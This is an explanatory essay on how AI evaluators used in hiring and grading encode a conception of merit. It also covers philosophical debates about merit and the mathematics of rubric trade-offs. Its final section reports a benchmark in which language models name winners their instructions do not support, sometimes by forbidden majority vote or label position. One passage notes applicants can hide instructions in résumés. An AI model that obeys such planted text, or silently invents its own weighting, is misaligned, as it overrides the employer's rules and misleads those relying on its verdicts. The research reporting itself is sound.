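# Whose conception of merit an AI evaluator should encode, and who decides

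## What an AI evaluator is told to look for

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or judges people, their work, or the outputs of other AI systems. In late 2026 such systems screen job applications, conduct and score interviews, grade essays, review research papers, and judge the answers of other AI models during training. Each works from a specification, which is everything that steers it towards one verdict over another: the qualities to reward, the evidence to use, the rule for weighing qualities against each other, the cut-off, the exceptions, and any target developers trained it on. A specification therefore contains a conception of merit, meaning the qualities or achievements that people believe justify choosing one candidate over another for a given purpose. Somebody chose that conception or left parts of it for the model to fill in.

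Hiring has the longest record of law and research on such choices. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. Among employers with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI somewhere in their HR work. Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring-team members and found that 87% used AI in at least one part of recruitment, most commonly résumé screening. Resume Genius's figure includes managers who draft job advertisements with a chatbot, whom SHRM's may well miss, so SHRM's is the safer guide to formal adoption. But it probably understates how often applicants encounter AI, since the largest employers have adopted it most and also draw many of the applications. According to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets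 as far the interview stage* (2026), AI filtering rejects the vast majority of applications.

Algorithms that assess recorded interview answers are also already in wide use, according to *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026). AI can conduct live interviews too. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent, and human recruiters then judged the interviews. The voice agent is a borderline case under the definition of an AI evaluator because it gathers evidence but leaves the judgment to people.

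### One posting becomes a specification

Greenhouse, a maker of recruiting software, offers its customers a sample request for a mid-level account executive in New York with experience selling subscription software and at least three years in sales. Turning this ordinary posting into something a machine can apply takes about six decisions.

The employer first has to decide what the job is for. A firm that wants new customers this quarter will favour different people from one that wants its existing customers to stay for years. A hiring manager usually makes this choice, and much of it may never be written down. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025), which draws on three interviews at a recruitment firm, reports that the client describes the vacancy to a recruiter, the recruiter writes the description and the technical requirements, and a matching tool ranks people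 against those requirements. The tool therefore receives the purpose second-hand. The purpose can also change during hiring. At a half-day workshop reported in *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025), recruiters and other specialists said that they often go back to the business to amend a specification and that they refine their criteria as they talk to candidates. An evaluator that sorted the applications before the first of those conversations would have applied the earlier version.

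The criteria are the qualities that the specification lists, and choosing them is a value choice about what counts at all. In most products the employer has final say over the criteria, but the vendor often proposes them. Greenhouse's assistant reads the existing job post and, before anyone types anything, drafts a set-up with skills and their importance levels, job titles, minimum years of experience, and filters that keep some applicants off the list altogether. A person must apply the draft before it takes effect, but they may not change it first, since a busy recruiter has every reason to accept something that looks finished. Other vendors set the criteria themselves. greytHR's *How are candidates scored using the AI-based profile scoring?* lists four criteria behind each score out of 100: skills, experience, qualifications and location. An employer may have good reason to care where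 an applicant lives, but it was the vendor who judged that location belongs in the same score as skill.

Somebody then has to decide what counts as evidence that an applicant meets each criterion, such as whether three years behind a shop counter count as three years in sales. Recruitee, another vendor, advises customers to write requirements that the application itself can answer with a yes or a no. This makes results more consistent, but it favours whatever people put in applications, and few applicants can document patience with an angry client. Developers also add evidence. In *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025), a comparison of candidate-search tools, the developers gave the AI judge LinkedIn profiles and added data on each past employer's size, revenue and funding rounds. Vendors and developers make most choices of this kind, and an employer may never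 learn of them.

The trade-off rule determines how strength on one criterion offsets weakness on another, through weights, priorities or thresholds. If one applicant has nine years in sales, none of it in software, and another has three years, all of it in software, either can rank higher, depending on the weights. In Workday's *Create Candidate Rating Template*, the employer's administrator enters a weight for each field. Hireology's *AI Match* puts the candidates with the most matched attributes at the top, which in effect weights every attribute equally. An employer who lists three software skills and one skill with people has therefore weighted software three to one, perhaps without noticing. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova and Zelenchuk, 2025) presents a system that scores technical fit and "culture fit" and applies explicit penalties for risk. OPM, the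 personnel agency of the US federal government, requires federal hiring offices that score by competency to hold documents showing that each competency is critical to the position, such as a job analysis or the recorded approval of subject experts.

Often nobody sets a rule for resolving conflicts between criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for cases where a language model declares a winner anyway, without stating the extra premise it needed. The evaluator then has implicit weights, meaning the importance it actually gives each attribute, which an outsider can infer only from its scores. A more capable model does not solve this because, as Pan and colleagues point out, better reasoning helps a model follow a rule but cannot supply one that is missing from the rubric.

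A cut-off turns scores into decisions, and where an employer sets it depends on how many good candidates the employer is willing to lose to save an hour of reading. Greenhouse's product sorts applicants into categories from "Strong" to "Limited", and the company says it never rejects anyone automatically. But a recruiter with 400 applications and one free afternoon will stop reading somewhere, and that point becomes the cut-off even if nobody intended it. Some employers set one deliberately. In a 2026 survey of hiring managers, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 19% had AI screen out some candidates by rules that people had set, and 6% let it advance or reject candidates with limited human review. In its *Operational readiness guide*, Greenhouse urges customers to write a policy on how scores lead to action.

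The last question is who may grant exceptions. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, distinguish interpreting evidence from waiving a requirement. A recruiter who accepts four years of running a market stall as "three years in sales" is interpreting evidence. A recruiter who accepts someone with two years because they seem gifted is waiving the requirement, which needs authority. An organisation might let ordinary recruiters interpret evidence but allow only an HR administrator to waive requirements. Some products enforce part of this division. Ashby's *AI-Assisted Application Review*, for example, lets only users with administrator rights edit a job's criteria. However, a language model receives the rules, the recruiter's requests and the applicant's résumé all as text, and an applicant can hide an instruction in the résumé. If the employer has not specified who may change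 what, whoever words a request most effectively can gain the power to make exceptions.

### Past decisions and written rubrics

An evaluator can acquire a conception of merit in two ways, the older of which is training on past outcomes or ratings. Developers collect labeled cases (whom recruiters contacted, whom managers hired, which of two answers a rater preferred) and fit a model that reproduces the labels, so they don't have to define merit explicitly. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris and Dennis, 2024) found little agreement on what the label should be. The trait predicted may be communication skills or commitment, the raters may be experts or online piece-workers, and the material they rate may be a mock interview or a YouTube video.

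Training an evaluator on past behaviour hides where its standard came from. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment AI, Zhao and Wei (2026) explain that labels from past behaviour mix up exposure, preference and qualification. Suppose no recruiter contacted a candidate. The search engine may have placed her on page four, recruiters may have preferred graduates of another university, or she may have been unable to do the job. The data record the same "no" in all three cases, so a model trained on them learns to mark her down in each. Zhao and Wei also caution that human agreement is not automatically the truth about who is qualified, so a close match with recruiters' decisions does not show that a model identifies qualified candidates.

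The second route is to write instructions for a language model to interpret. These often take the form of a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check one by one. In Ashby, the employer writes the criteria, and the model searches each résumé for evidence that the applicant "Meets" or "Does not Meet" each one. The great advantage of written instructions is that anyone with access can read the standard and object to it.

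Written instructions hide the choices that their wording leaves open. The AI judge in *Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* had a prompt of a few lines. It had to pick which of two profiles was the "better match" for a recruiter's search, consider every specific requirement, and check whether either person was overqualified or underqualified. The developers did not define "better match". They also included the contested idea that a person can be too good for a job, without saying how much this should count against a candidate. A veteran salesperson who wants a quieter job could lose on that instruction alone, even if the recruiter never asked for it.

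In practice the routes overlap. A language model that reads "strong communicator" in an employer's rubric interprets "strong" according to its training on text and ratings from people the employer has never met. When a vendor promises that customers define the criteria, customers choose the words, but the model's developer has already shaped much of how the model interprets them. Rubrics can also shape models. Chen and colleagues describe developers who use rubric scores as a training signal. A model produces answers, an evaluator scores them against the rubric, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. Whatever the rubric's writers considered good then becomes part of how the new model behaves, even long after people stop consulting the rubric. According to Chen and colleagues, the earlier practice of giving each answer a single reward number had the further drawback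 of combining many qualities into one coarse signal.

### Accuracy, rightness and entitlement

Arguments about AI evaluators tend to conflate three questions: whether the evaluator applies its standard accurately, whether the standard is the right one, and who was entitled to set it. Good evidence on one question may not help answer the others.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) isolates accuracy by taking a job description, extracting its required and preferred qualifications, and generating pairs of résumés in which one candidate has every relevant qualification of the other and at least one more. Nobody who accepts the job description can dispute which candidate is better, so a screener that picks the other one has made a mistake. The design works because it avoids the hard judgments by counting all relevant qualifications as equally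 important and taking the job description as given. A screener could therefore pass every test while applying a foolish job description.

Work psychologists use "validity" broadly to mean the degree to which evidence supports the way a score is used. In hiring, researchers often report it as the correlation between the score and a performance measure, such as supervisor ratings or sales, that the selection method should predict. Psychologists call this measure "the criterion", which is different from the criteria in a rubric. A high correlation is some evidence that a standard is right, because it ties the score to something beyond the employer's hunches, but this evidence is only as good as the performance measure. If a firm's best first-year sellers drive customers away in the third year, a method that accurately predicts first-year sales is predicting the wrong outcome.

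Fairness between groups also bears on rightness. Disparate impact means a markedly lower selection rate for a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, under a practice that is neutral on its face. The American rule of thumb for it is the 80% rule. If 50 of every 100 men pass a filter and 35 of every 100 women do, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the threshold and large enough a gap to raise a question. The employer may then be legally required to show job-relatedness, meaning that the filter is tied to the demands of the job. Greenhouse has an outside auditor compare its matching tool's results across groups and test whether names, gendered words or hobbies alter how the tool treats a person. Both checks are worthwhile, but a lottery would also pass them, so they leave much about merit open.

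Who is entitled to decide is a question of legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if those subject to it have reason to accept it, even if they would have chosen otherwise. Accuracy does not make it legitimate. In a YouGov poll that TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* reported in August 2026, 64% of Britons rejected the use of AI to filter job applications, and Fortune (2026) reported that about 38% of candidates had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview. Neither figure separates people who may doubt the machines' accuracy from those who may object however well they work. Pan and colleagues leave the choice of criteria, scales and permissible trade-offs to "stakeholders" without specifying who those are. Commercial terms define duties more clearly than authority. Workday's terms for its skills-matching feature make customers responsible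 for their own legal obligations, including any testing that anti-discrimination law may require. Workday also reserves the right to change the feature, with advance notice where reasonably possible, so an employer can be legally responsible for a standard that another company can change.

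## Philosophical arguments about what merit is

An employer who tells an AI evaluator to pick the best candidate assumes that somebody is the best, but philosophers disagree about what would make that true. Some think merit depends on a purpose, so nobody can say who merits a job without first saying what the job, or the society around it, is for. Others think a person can deserve a job whatever the employer's purposes are, and that a hiring rule that passes her over is unjust even if it serves those purposes perfectly. On the first view, whoever writes the evaluator's specification partly decides what merit is, while on the second, the writer can be wrong about merit even when the purpose is clear.

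### Merit as fitness for a purpose

In a passage of the *Politics* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023), Aristotle argues that when flute players are equally skilled, there is no reason to give the better flutes to those of better birth. He says the best flute should go to the best player, even if good birth were a finer thing than flute-playing, because birth contributes nothing to the playing. The qualities that count therefore depend on what someone is handing out.

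In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that each person's share of a good should be proportional to their merit. If A and B have equal merit and C has twice as much as either, then A and B should each get 25 of 100 units and C should get 50. A job can't be divided, so the person with the most merit gets it. Someone has to decide what merit consists of and measure it before the shares can be calculated.

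Aristotle's rule that the best flutes should go to the best players depends on what flutes are for. Nearly everyone agrees on that, though a music school might still lend its best instruments to the students who would improve most. The purpose of a job is harder to agree on, because two employers can advertise the same sales post for different purposes, and Aristotle's rule will then select different candidates.

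In "Merit and Justice" (2000), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen complained that whatever the virtues of meritocracy, "clarity is not one of them". People might reward an action because they admire it, regardless of its results, or because rewards encourage actions with good results. Sen works mainly with the second idea, under which an action is meritorious if rewarding it helps to bring about a good society. Merit is therefore not fully defined until someone says what a good society is like. If a good society avoids large inequalities, that aim helps to determine what counts as merit, so merit and equality do not have to conflict. A medical school that wants the best research and one that wants doctors for districts that have none can both select on merit from the same applicants and admit different people.

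In *Merit and meritocracy*, first published in 1978, the philosopher Norman Daniels (2010) asks in what sense a person who could do a job better than anyone else available has a claim to it. He answers that merit is a fit between abilities and positions, and that the reason to respect this fit is productivity. He argues that employers should assign people to jobs so that the whole set of jobs gets done as productively as possible.

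An odd result of this view, which Daniels accepts, is that the best candidate for a job sometimes should not get it. Suppose Jack and Jill both want job A, and Jill is better than Jack at both A and B. In invented numbers, Jill would produce 10 units in A and 9 in B, while Jack would produce 8 in A and 3 in B. The total is 13 with Jill in A and Jack in B, and 17 the other way round, so Jill should get B even though she is the better candidate for A and prefers it. Daniels counts her disappointment against this assignment, but it may not be large enough to change the answer. An evaluator that scores applicants for one vacancy at a time would miss the better assignment, because it would compare Jill and Jack only for job A. Whether to fill jobs one at a time or together is therefore also a choice about merit, and a list of criteria would not show it.

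Daniels also separated the question of who should hold a job from that of what it should pay. A hospital can appoint the ablest surgeon whether it pays surgeons much more than porters or only a little more.

### Desert before institutions

Deriving merit from productivity or the good society seems to leave some people with grounds for complaint. Mulligan (2018) takes such complaints seriously in *Justice and the Meritocratic State*. He thinks that justice consists in giving people what they deserve, and that every claim of desert has the form "X deserves y on the basis of z." The basis has to be a fact about X, so nobody deserves prison for someone else's crime. It also has to fit the thing deserved, which is why baking a cobbler doesn't make anyone deserve a Nobel Prize.

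Desert of this kind exists before any institution writes its rules. Mulligan imagines a race whose organisers add a minute to the time of every black runner. William, who is white, finishes in 4:30. Brian, who is black, finishes in 4:00, but the organisers record 5:00. Under the rules William is entitled to the medal, but Brian deserves it, and the organisers ought to change the rules. Brouwer (2025), in *Meritocracy*, calls William's kind of merit "institutional". A bank's chief executive has it too if she met her contract's terms for a bonus, even if she loaded the bank with too much debt. An AI evaluator's score measures institutional merit, since at best it shows how well a candidate meets the specification.

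Mulligan borrows an argument from the philosopher George Sher to show that merit has a deeper basis. People spend years preparing for work they want, and a selector who looks only at their ability to do it treats them as agents whose efforts can shape their lives. If selectors look at family connections or race instead, that effort is wasted. But Mulligan also thinks that explanation has a limit. When asked why a basis for desert must fit its object, he answers that there is no "why" and that this is simply our concept of justice. That answer won't persuade a reader who doubts the concept.

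John Rawls argued that people owe their talents to genes and upbringing, which they did nothing to earn, so talents cannot be a basis for deserving anything. Mulligan replies that natural traits are part of who a person is, but he concedes the point about upbringing. He holds that people deserve jobs on merit only if they had an equal opportunity to develop that merit. If some firefighters had time to study for a promotion exam while their colleagues had extra duties, Mulligan thinks the top scorers do not deserve promotion, even if they would make better officers. On his view, an AI evaluator that measures only applicants' current abilities could use the right criteria and apply them accurately, yet still not identify who deserves the job.

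David Miller defends a more modest version, in which desert is one principle of justice alongside need and equality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller favours hiring by merit because it generally brings people's incomes closest to what they contribute. When an employer passes over the best-qualified applicant, that applicant loses the chance to earn what her work would have been worth. Unlike Mulligan, Miller still ties merit to output.

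Mulligan's hiring principle makes it unjust to reject someone on grounds that are irrelevant to merit, but it does not say how to weigh the relevant grounds. For anyone writing a specification, this gap is the most useful part of his theory. A baseball team that picks its third baseman purely for fielding, ignoring his batting, may have chosen foolishly but has done nothing unjust. Mulligan gave a second example on The Inequality Podcast in 2026, in conversation with the economist Steven Durlauf. A university department that hired only people who bring in grant money would have hired on merit, because raising money is a merit in a professor, even if they were all bad teachers and bad researchers who made each other miserable. The theory therefore restricts the criteria but leaves the trade-off rule almost entirely to the employer, even though it is the theory in which merit depends least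 on anyone's choice.

### Daryl and the widget factory

In one thought experiment, Daryl and John apply to a widget factory. Daryl is faster, more skilled, more careful and more collegial than John. But the factory is full of racists who dislike Daryl's race, so he would make fewer widgets an hour there than John. In the version in Mulligan's book, Daryl is called Matt, and his co-workers sabotage his work.

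If merit is predicted output, John has more of it, but few people want to say that. Mulligan thinks the job should go to the better widget-maker and that the lost widgets are irrelevant. A utilitarian might hire John for the results, but could still call him the less meritorious candidate. Both sides can therefore agree that merit and output are different, and disagree only about which should decide who gets the job.

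The case poses a problem for anyone who trains an evaluator on performance data. A model trained on the factory's records could predict Daryl's output correctly and still judge him by the wrong standard. Better data might fix the misleading labels described in section one, which mix up ability with recruiters' preferences, but it would not fix the standard.

One repair is to predict output under decent conditions. Durlauf suggested something similar in the interview when he described an idealised workplace in which colleagues behave properly. This handles Daryl's case well, but someone has to decide which conditions to idealise. If Daryl's colleagues slowed down because he insulted them, an employer would rightly count that against him. Sen's account can also favour Daryl, if a good society is one where employers don't give in to racists. The verdict then depends on that view of society,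 as Sen said judgments of merit do.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin changed his mind about whether a physical trait that makes someone more useful to an institution counts as merit. In 1985 he argued that if a black doctor's colour would, regrettably, help him to do a particular medical job better, "that black skin is by the same token 'merit' as well". By 2000 he no longer thought so. "We do not count a person's height as a virtue or a merit," he wrote, although a tall student may contribute more to a university's basketball team. He still thought that a selector may consider height, or race, where it serves the institution's goals, but he no longer called it merit. On this later view, a basketball coach who selected strictly on merit would have to ignore how tall the players are.

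Wisniewska (2024), in *Merit and Reaction Qualifications*, tries to draw the line more exactly. A reaction qualification is an applicant's ability to get a desired response from customers, colleagues or an audience. In her case *Race*, an unprejudiced shoe-shop owner hires a white salesperson because her customers are racist and will buy more from him. In *Looks*, a record label chooses between two equally good singers and signs the more attractive one. Andrew Mason, whose view Wisniewska criticises, would have selectors ignore such reactions whenever there are weighty moral reasons against counting them, which probably rules out both decisions. Wisniewska thinks this misses a difference between the cases, because looks are currently part of a pop singer's job, though that standard may be unjust, while race is not part of a shoe salesperson's job.

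Wisniewska argues that race is not part of a salesperson's job even if it affects sales, because a person can advance an employer's ends without doing the job well. A salesperson who is good at blackmail could sell a lot of shoes, yet nobody would say that blackmail makes them better qualified. She proposes that a reaction qualification counts as merit only if relying on it is transparent and does not violate the community's norms against discrimination. Transparent means that applicants could have expected the qualification from the common understanding of the job and prepared for it. Transparency is not enough on its own, because if everyone expects pop singers to be white, a label that prefers white singers is transparent but still discriminates.

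The transparency condition may matter more for AI than for shoe shops. Wisniewska's example of unfair assessment is judging nurses on whether they can code in JavaScript. A model trained on enough data could find a trait just as remote from nursing that does predict good nurses. By her reasoning, that trait would not count as merit, because nobody could have planned a career around it. She suspects that announcing an idiosyncratic standard in advance would not fully solve the problem. Her argument concerns people's reactions, so applying it to every predictor extends it, but the underlying reason, that people need to be able to plan their lives, still applies.

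The test's weakness is that it accepts common conceptions of jobs as they are. Wisniewska admits this and describes her principle as a tool for imperfect societies. For instance, she is unsure about discrimination by body size, where norms seem to be forming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further cases that no theory has settled, such as a saleswoman whose beauty brings in customers, or a female gynaecologist whom many patients would prefer.

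### The case against meritocracy

Critics of meritocracy make at least three different claims: that institutions measure merit badly, that people already in good positions decide what merit means, and that meritocracy does harm even when institutions measure merit well. These problems need different remedies, and a reply to one claim often doesn't answer the others.

The objection that merit is measured badly is the one most compatible with valuing merit. Sturm and Guinier (1996), in *The Future of Affirmative Action*, say they are not attacking merit itself. They accept what they call functional merit, the qualities a person needs to do a job well, but object that paper-and-pencil tests reveal more about past opportunity than about future performance. How well tests predict performance is a matter for validation studies. Mulligan replies that objections like this are arguments for merit.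 In 2003 the city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam that left no black candidate eligible, and then refused to certify the results. The white and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued and eventually won in the Supreme Court. The city's supporters said that the questions were outdated or had little to do with fighting fires. Mulligan points out that they were complaining that the exam failed to find the best officers.

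He is right about the exam, but his reply doesn't cover one of Sturm and Guinier's own examples. In a Boston Review essay, they describe police departments that favour strength, speed and military experience. These are the right qualities for subduing dangerous suspects, but if police work also means calming disputes and winning people's trust, they are not enough, even if a department measures them perfectly. An informal survey found that in some New York housing projects, women officers who could not rely on brawn became mentors to teenage boys, and public safety improved. A better strength test would not have identified these women, because the disagreement is about what the police are for.

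Sturm and Guinier add that institutions rarely say what they would count as success, and that people often develop ability by doing the job. Their example is Bernice, a lawyer who shared the post of general counsel with two others for nine months after a merger. She had not seen herself as a serious contender, but she handled a series of crises unusually well and got the job. An evaluator reading her file beforehand could not have detected strengths that she didn't know she had. Such trials are expensive, and no employer can run one for 400 applicants. For larger numbers, Sturm and Guinier would use tests, if at all, only to screen out people who could not learn the job. They would choose among the rest by other means, such as portfolios of work or a lottery.

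In "The Myth of Merit", a chapter of *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Iris Marion Young argued that selecting on merit looks fair only if selectors can measure each person's technical competence without bringing in values or culture. She thought this was impossible for most jobs, because the work is too varied, much of it depends on discretion, and individual contributions are hard to separate when people work together. In large organisations, the person who rates the work may also hardly know it. Selectors then fall back on attitude, manner and whether someone fits in. Merit criteria are therefore "normative and cultural rather than neutrally scientific", a phrase of Young's that Sturm and Guinier quote. Since people who already hold good positions write and apply these criteria, they tend to favour similar people. Young wanted the criteria set democratically.

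Young's premise that criteria reflect values is hard to deny, and Aristotle and Sen could both accept it. But it doesn't follow that merit is a myth. A care home that prefers gentle staff has made a value judgment, and a good one. Nor does it follow that incumbents always choose badly. Whether they do has to be shown job by job.

Mulligan thinks it is usually obvious what counts as merit in a given context, since everyone knows, for example, that a third baseman needs quick reflexes and a strong arm. For harder cases, he proposes that selectors may use a characteristic only if all reasonable people familiar with the job consider it relevant. He argues that this rule would have protected gay applicants even when some respectable people thought homosexuality was an illness, because other reasonable people disagreed. But the rule can only remove criteria, so if one reasonable police chief thinks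 mentoring is irrelevant to policing, selectors can't consider it. Young's worry also still applies, because the people familiar with a job are mostly those who already do it.

A better reply is that movements against discrimination have drawn on the idea of merit for centuries, a point for which Brouwer cites Adrian Wooldridge's *The Aristocracy of Talent* (2021). John Stuart Mill argued for women's access to education and jobs on the ground that merit, not birth, is the only rightful claim to power. Orchestras that audition players behind a screen apply the same principle. So appeals to merit have worked at least as well for outsiders as for incumbents. Young could still answer that a screen hides who is playing but does not change the jury's idea of good playing.

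The complaint about social harm is the oldest of the three, at least in the modern debate. The sociologist Michael Young popularised the word "meritocracy" in a satire, *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), in which merit is intelligence plus effort. In Daniel Bell's 1972 retelling in *The Public Interest*, every adult in Young's Britain with an IQ above 125 belongs to the ruling class by about 1990. The system measures people accurately, and this leads to a revolt. In 2001, as Brouwer recounts, Young asked politicians to stop using the word as praise. Michael Sandel's *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) argues that people who lose a contest they believe to be fair must blame themselves, while the winners grow arrogant, and that the resulting humiliation helps explain populism. Daniel Markovits, in *The Meritocracy Trap* (2019), describes how successful parents put money and training into their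 children, who then really do outperform everyone else.

Mulligan replies to these criticisms that the United States is not a meritocracy. He argues that many of its rich owe their position to inheritance, connections or control over their own pay, and that any meritocracy worth defending includes equal opportunity, which he would secure with heavy inheritance taxes and good schooling for every child. This answers critics who blame merit for inequalities that have other causes. It is less convincing against Markovits, because much of the advantage he describes comes from parents' time and attention, which an inheritance tax can't touch. How far a state may interfere with families to secure equal opportunity is still disputed.

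On humiliation, Mulligan says that people resent losing to someone better much less than losing to someone with family connections, and that doing a suitable job well is a source of dignity at any level. Durlauf adds that aristocracies bred more contempt than meritocracies do. Among Sandel's reviewers, Andrew Adonis objected that a revolt against meritocracy would be unlikely to choose leaders as privileged and well credentialed as Boris Johnson and Donald Trump, while Elizabeth Anderson accepted the diagnosis but criticised the remedies. None of this fully answers Michael Young's point, because people might feel less resentment after a fair contest but also more shame.

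If the complaint about social harm is right, making an evaluator more accurate will not help and might make things worse, since a more reliable verdict is harder to dismiss. The remedies have to reduce how much depends on the score. Sandel would have elite universities reject applicants who could not do the work and choose among the rest by lottery. Daniels's separation of jobs from pay is another remedy, because a society can select its surgeons on merit without letting the selection determine how well everyone lives.

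### What "select on merit" leaves out

An instruction to select on merit is incomplete on every account here. Aristotle, Sen and Daniels all need someone to supply a purpose. Mulligan can say that Daryl deserves the job without one, but he needs a purpose to explain what is wrong with the department of grant-winners. He calls it stupid, and it is, because a university is also for teaching and research.

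Some ways of completing the instruction are worse than others. A police department that says it wants less violence but hires for brawn may have chosen criteria that defeat its purpose, and evidence can show that. Other criteria serve the employer's end in a way unrelated to doing the job, as in the shoe shop and the blackmail case. The end itself can also be bad. A firm that wanted workers too desperate to complain could write a rubric that rewarded desperation, and an evaluator could apply it accurately. On Sen's account, the rubric is faulty because no plausible view of a good society calls for rewarding desperation. Mulligan's principle also excludes it, because desperation has no bearing on how well anyone does the work.

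Many ways of completing the instruction withstand these objections. If one philosophy department cares most about teaching and another about research, neither is mistaken.

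## What the mathematics of scoring leaves undecided

Those two philosophy departments could agree on how good every applicant's teaching and research are and still hire different people. One can calculate how much a specification leaves open when nobody has set the trade-off rule.

### Two candidates and three criteria

Pan and colleagues describe a specification as a list of criteria, a scoring map and a set of admissible weights. The scoring map compares two candidates and gives a difference for each criterion, positive where the first candidate is better and negative where the second is. The weights are the criteria's shares of importance, which cannot be negative and add up to 1. A specification may admit only one weighting, a range of them, or, if it contains no trade-off rule, every possible one.

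Suppose candidate A scores 9 for technical skill, 6 for reliability and 4 for mentoring, while B scores 6, 7 and 8. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A gets 7.4 and B gets 6.6. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, A gets 6.1 and B gets 7.1, so B now ranks first even though neither candidate's individual scores have changed.

Few employers could defend an exact figure like 0.6, but many would commit to a looser rule, such as "technical skill weighs at least as much as each other criterion". Either candidate can still win under this rule. A's lead over B is a weighted sum, so its largest and smallest values occur at the corners of the set of weightings the rule allows, and only those need checking. A leads by 3 if technical skill gets all the weight, and by 1 if it shares the weight equally with reliability. B leads by 0.5 if technical skill shares the weight equally with mentoring, and by 2/3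 if all three criteria weigh the same.

A rule that technical skill must weigh at least 0.6 is enough to put A ahead. In the worst case for A, the remaining 0.4 all goes to mentoring, and A still leads by 0.2.

| Rule for the weights | A minus B | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | A |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.0 | B |
| Technical skill weighs at least as much as each other criterion | −2/3 to 3 | Undecided |
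| Technical skill weighs at least 0.6 | 0.2 to 3 | A |

On Pan and colleagues' definition, a specification supports a verdict only if every admissible weighting gives the same winner. Tightening the specification can settle an undecided pair, but it can never reverse a verdict it already supported. A is certain to win if technical skill weighs more than 4/7, or about 0.57, and B is certain to win if it weighs less than 1/4. Two managers who want it to weigh 0.6 and 0.8 can therefore choose A without settling their disagreement. But Pan and colleagues caution that such agreement does not show that the criteria are complete or the trade-offs legitimate. If the criteria omit honesty, for example, A could win under every weighting despite being dishonest.

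Without a trade-off rule, one candidate can safely be ranked above another only if it dominates, meaning it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Dominance gets harder to achieve as criteria are added. If each comparison can come out better, worse or the same, five criteria produce 243 possible patterns, and 180 of them (74%) are conflicts in which each candidate has some advantage. With ten criteria, 97% of the patterns are conflicts. Conflicts are rarer in practice because a candidate that is strong on one criterion tends to be strong on others. In HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI models on four criteria, one model dominated in 78% of 30,425 comparisons. Still, a longer rubric leaves more for the trade-off rule to decide, even though it looks more thorough.

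The scoring map also changes the effect of the weights. With equal weights, B leads by 2/3, but if the employer marks mentoring out of 5 instead of 10, so that the scores become 2 and 4, A and B tie. Equal weights therefore mean little until somebody has fixed the scales. Pan and colleagues note that vetoes and strict priorities need rules separate from the weights. A minimum of 5 out of 10 for mentoring, for example, eliminates A however brilliant A's technical work is.

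### When a language model picks a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether language models name a winner when their instructions do not support one. Because a model could also go wrong by misreading the material, the researchers used simple tasks, such as picking the larger of two numbers, and five criteria that a program can check: a correct answer, the required supporting facts, the right format, brevity, and the use of a particular word.

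In the strictest version, the models received a complete rule and, instead of the answers themselves, a list showing which answer was better on each criterion or that the two were equal. An answer won if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the answers were equal on every criterion, the model had to say so, and if each was better on at least one, it had to return "underdetermined". The instructions prohibited inferring weights, setting priorities or taking a majority vote.

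Six open-weight models, answering without a reasoning step, were right on all 2,566 pairs with a dominant answer and all 289 equal pairs. On the 1,345 conflicts, the share of cases in which they still named a winner ranged from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B). A problem with understanding the format is unlikely to explain this, because they made no errors on the other pairs.

The researchers then swapped the labels of the two answers, and many verdicts followed the label. GLM-4-9B, for example, picked whichever answer was labelled A both times on 766 pairs. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer both times, and that answer was always ahead on more criteria. The stable verdicts therefore all matched a majority vote, which the instructions had ruled out.

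A majority vote would pick B over A in the example above, by two criteria to one, even though B's lead on reliability is a single point. The result also depends on how the employer divides the list. If the employer splits technical skill into coding, testing and design, and A is better at all three, A wins by three to two.

Reasoning fixed most of this. With reasoning switched on, two of the six models and a newer one, Qwen3.8-27B, made only 2 errors in 9,720 judgments of conflicting pairs and none on the other pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol also had to read the answers themselves. It judged 200 conflicting pairs in both orders and followed the explicit rule all 400 times.

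Reasoning did not help when the prompt gave no rule for trading off the criteria. GPT-6.1-sol could answer "underdetermined", but it named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments. In all 176, its own breakdown showed a conflict, and in 119 of them it gave no premise that would justify its choice. It named a winner in 5% of cases where each answer was ahead on one criterion, 66% of two-to-one splits and 96% of four-to-one splits. A four-to-one lead can be a poor reason to name a winner, because with these criteria the four could be supporting facts, format, brevity and a required word, and the one could be giving the correct answer.

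A good rule also doesn't help if the evaluator scores the criteria differently from the people it is meant to represent. In the MultiPref dataset, four people compared each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues took 23 conflicting pairs on which all four people agreed about which answer was better on each criterion. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Both models followed the rule, but they had scored the criteria differently from the people and so judged one answer dominant.

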